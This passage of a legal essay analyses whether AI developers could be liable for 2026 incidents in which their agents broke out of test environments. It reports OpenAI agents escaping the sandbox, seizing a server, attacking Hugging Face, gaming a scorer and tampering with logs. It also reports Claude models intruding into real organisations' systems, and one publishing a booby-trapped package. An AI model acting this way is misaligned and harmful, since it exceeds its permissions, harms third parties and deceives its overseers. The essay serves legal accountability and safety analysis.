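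By 26 May, OpenAI had actual knowledge that its agents were communicating without permission and reaching the internet, at least through the team that saw them do it. It had at most constructive knowledge of the earlier events, since reasonable monitoring would arguably have revealed them. The events of May and June are the equivalent of Maltoni's rat studies for the vinyl chloride producers, because they involved the developer's own models under realistic conditions. The July attackers included agents trained while the notes and the internet access were available.

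OpenAI's best defence is that it acted on what it found. Before resuming the tests, it shut down the server, revoked the agents' credentials, fixed the known flaws and told the server's maker about the vulnerability. The agents then used a previously unknown flaw. If foreseeability means foreseeing that particular flaw, OpenAI could not have done so. If it is enough to foresee the general kind of event, OpenAI knew that these agents looked for ways out and had found more than one, and it resumed the tests two days after discovering that they had taken over a server.

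The general view is more convincing here because one precaution would have dealt with both flaws. After the attack, OpenAI removed Artifactory from the agents' environment. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 would generally bar a plaintiff from using that change to prove negligence, but the plaintiff might be able to use it for another purpose, such as showing that the precaution was feasible if OpenAI denied it. Most courts don't extend the rule to a company's analysis of what went wrong, so a jury would probably hear OpenAI's statement that "some early signals" could have triggered an earlier response.

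Punitive damages would be harder to win. OpenAI says the leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents did not realize at the time that the notes existed or what they meant. California, where OpenAI is based, allows punitive damages against a company only if an officer, director or managing agent was personally at fault or knowingly approved the conduct. A memo to the medical director, like the one at Monsanto, would have met that requirement more easily than an on-call responder's advice.

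The weakness of this timeline is that it comes from OpenAI. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, summarises their findings that about 1,200 agents used the message board and found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours. The agents then spent days trying to trick the scorer into accepting it, and tried to tamper with logs.

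But Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July, so they could not judge the company's response to the May and June warnings, which matter most to a plaintiff. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the company as having missed several warnings and failed to act on them. This is broadly fair, but it omits that responders shut down the server on 5 July.

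### Anthropic's open connection

The break-ins by Anthropic's models involved a different kind of mistake, in which the company and its evaluation partner, Irregular, left an internet connection open during tests whose instructions said there was none. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching 141,006 of its cybersecurity test runs for cases in which a model had reached the internet. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems, the earliest in April.

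Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. At that rate, a company running a million similar tests would expect about 43 break-ins. The rate is a poor forecast because it would change with the tests and the errors in setting them up. Even so, a developer running tests on this scale can't treat an event as unforeseeable just because it is rare.

Anthropic says the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That may help the company's reputation, but it would not necessarily help in court, because a jury can understand without any theory of how models behave that a company running a hacking exercise should check whether the computers are connected to the outside world. Anthropic acknowledges that checking the connections, or watching the logs as the tests ran, could have exposed the problem sooner.

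The models' behaviour still matters, because in the most serious case Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that the company it was attacking was real, but carried on. Mythos 5 concluded that publishing a booby-trapped software package would be wrong if the internet were real, but then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. Fifteen real systems ran the package, including one belonging to a security company. An earlier study of models that mistake reality for a test would have given developers better notice of that danger than a study of blackmail, though these incidents now provide that notice.

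Anthropic was much quicker to tell people than the vinyl chloride producers were. It identified the three incidents on 24 July, contacted the organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The American producers took five and a half months to tell the government about Maltoni's rats. The two organisations Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions. But Anthropic's transcripts had been available since April, so a plaintiff could argue that the company should have known of the incidents about three months earlier.

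### Can a developer say that nobody could have predicted it?

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues that when a model's behaviour surprises its developer, courts should find proximate cause if the developer could anticipate the general risk, even if not the specific harm. He also thinks that negligence claims fail when no reasonable precaution could have prevented the behaviour, and that developers should face strict liability instead.

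Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model with a serious danger that its maker cannot reduce may itself be careless. A developer that argued it could not reduce the danger would invite punitive damages. He has found no case in which an AI developer answered a claim about dangerously misaligned behaviour by saying nobody could have predicted it. Each developer has instead said that it took reasonable precautions. Published research is likely to reinforce this pattern, because a company that has written papers about a behaviour can hardly call it unpredictable.

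Abungu argues that developers choose to build systems that perform well but are hard to understand and predict, so they shouldn't benefit from the resulting uncertainty. When deciding duty, he would have courts accept as foreseeable that an autonomous agent may cause physical injury through misalignment, malfunction or misuse, and leave breach and proximate cause to the facts of each case. A plaintiff would no longer need a study to establish a duty, but she would still need one to show what the developer should have done. His proposal covers only personal injury, so it would not help Hugging Face.

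Ramakrishnan identifies another problem for Hugging Face. Products liability applies to products that a company sells or distributes, and OpenAI had not released the research model that led the attack. Any claim over that model would therefore have to be for negligence, which often does not compensate purely financial losses. Ramakrishnan suggests that courts recognise a duty modelled on computer-crime law, so that victims can recover when a model does something that would be a crime if a person did it.

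Weil also notes the difficulty of proving that more care would have prevented the injury. A plaintiff who shows that a developer skipped a safety test must still show that the test would have made a difference. AI research may help plaintiffs more on this point than the rat studies did, because developers also publish tests of precautions. OpenAI reports that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold with the settings it uses for ChatGPT, and that its automatic reviewer would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. OpenAI could reply that it had switched off safeguards to measure the model's capabilities, but a jury could still ask why it put nothing in their place.

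Some courts already make causation easier to prove. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), the Second Circuit held that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain type of accident more likely, and an accident of that type happens, a jury may infer that the act caused it. Ramakrishnan would also let a jury infer negligence when a model behaves in a way that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it. If courts adopted that rule, plaintiffs would rely on published studies less to prove negligence and more to seek punitive damages.

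Plaintiffs may also struggle to find independent experts to explain the studies. Ramakrishnan notes that many independent evaluators are former employees of the leading developers and depend on them for access to their models. These ties don't make the evaluators' findings wrong, but the vinyl chloride plaintiffs could turn to government scientists and historians who didn't need the producers' permission to work.

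### What the law makes developers disclose

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has been in force since January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and bars materially false or misleading statements about those risks. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline. According to Ramakrishnan, both laws cover models that carry out serious crimes without meaningful human oversight.

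These laws will produce more dated documents, but California sets a high threshold for reporting incidents. One category covers loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury, and the Hugging Face attack is not known to have hurt anyone. Another covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The agents' attempts to fool the scorer might qualify, though OpenAI could argue that they were only cheating on a test. The federal duty to report chemical risks is much broader, because it applies even if no one has been injured. California also exempts incident reports from its public records law, so a victim might not learn of one without a lawsuit.

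Publication has a different effect under the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software, including AI, that reaches the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim for a defect without proving that the producer was careless. The producer can defend itself by showing that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. In 1997 the EU's Court of Justice, interpreting the previous directive, said that knowledge counts against the producer only if it was accessible. A published study of the same defect would therefore make the defence very hard to use, even if a competitor had written it.

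A study kept secret might not, which could encourage secrecy. The directive makes secrecy less useful by letting courts order a producer to disclose evidence and presume a defect if it refuses. But only individuals can claim under the directive, and a model that never leaves the laboratory may not count as a product on the market, so a company in Hugging Face's position would have to use ordinary negligence law.

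Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider extra damages for developers that cause harm and failed to discover and disclose the incident, or failed to employ independent investigators. This would make ignorance more expensive, which punitive damages for concealment fail to do. But developers would pay only after a successful lawsuit, so he thinks the law must also require them to investigate risks in advance. He doesn't propose to shield safety research from lawsuits. METR wants companies to log incidents of misbehaviour and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones or review the findings.

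The law on air-crash investigations offers a compromise for those inquiries. In US suits for damages, plaintiffs cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence, but they can use the investigators' factual findings. A similar rule for AI would keep the investigators' opinions about blame from the jury but let jurors see the logs, the dates and the company's own messages. It would protect candour better than a general privilege, because a developer could not use it to hide what its staff had written before the accident.
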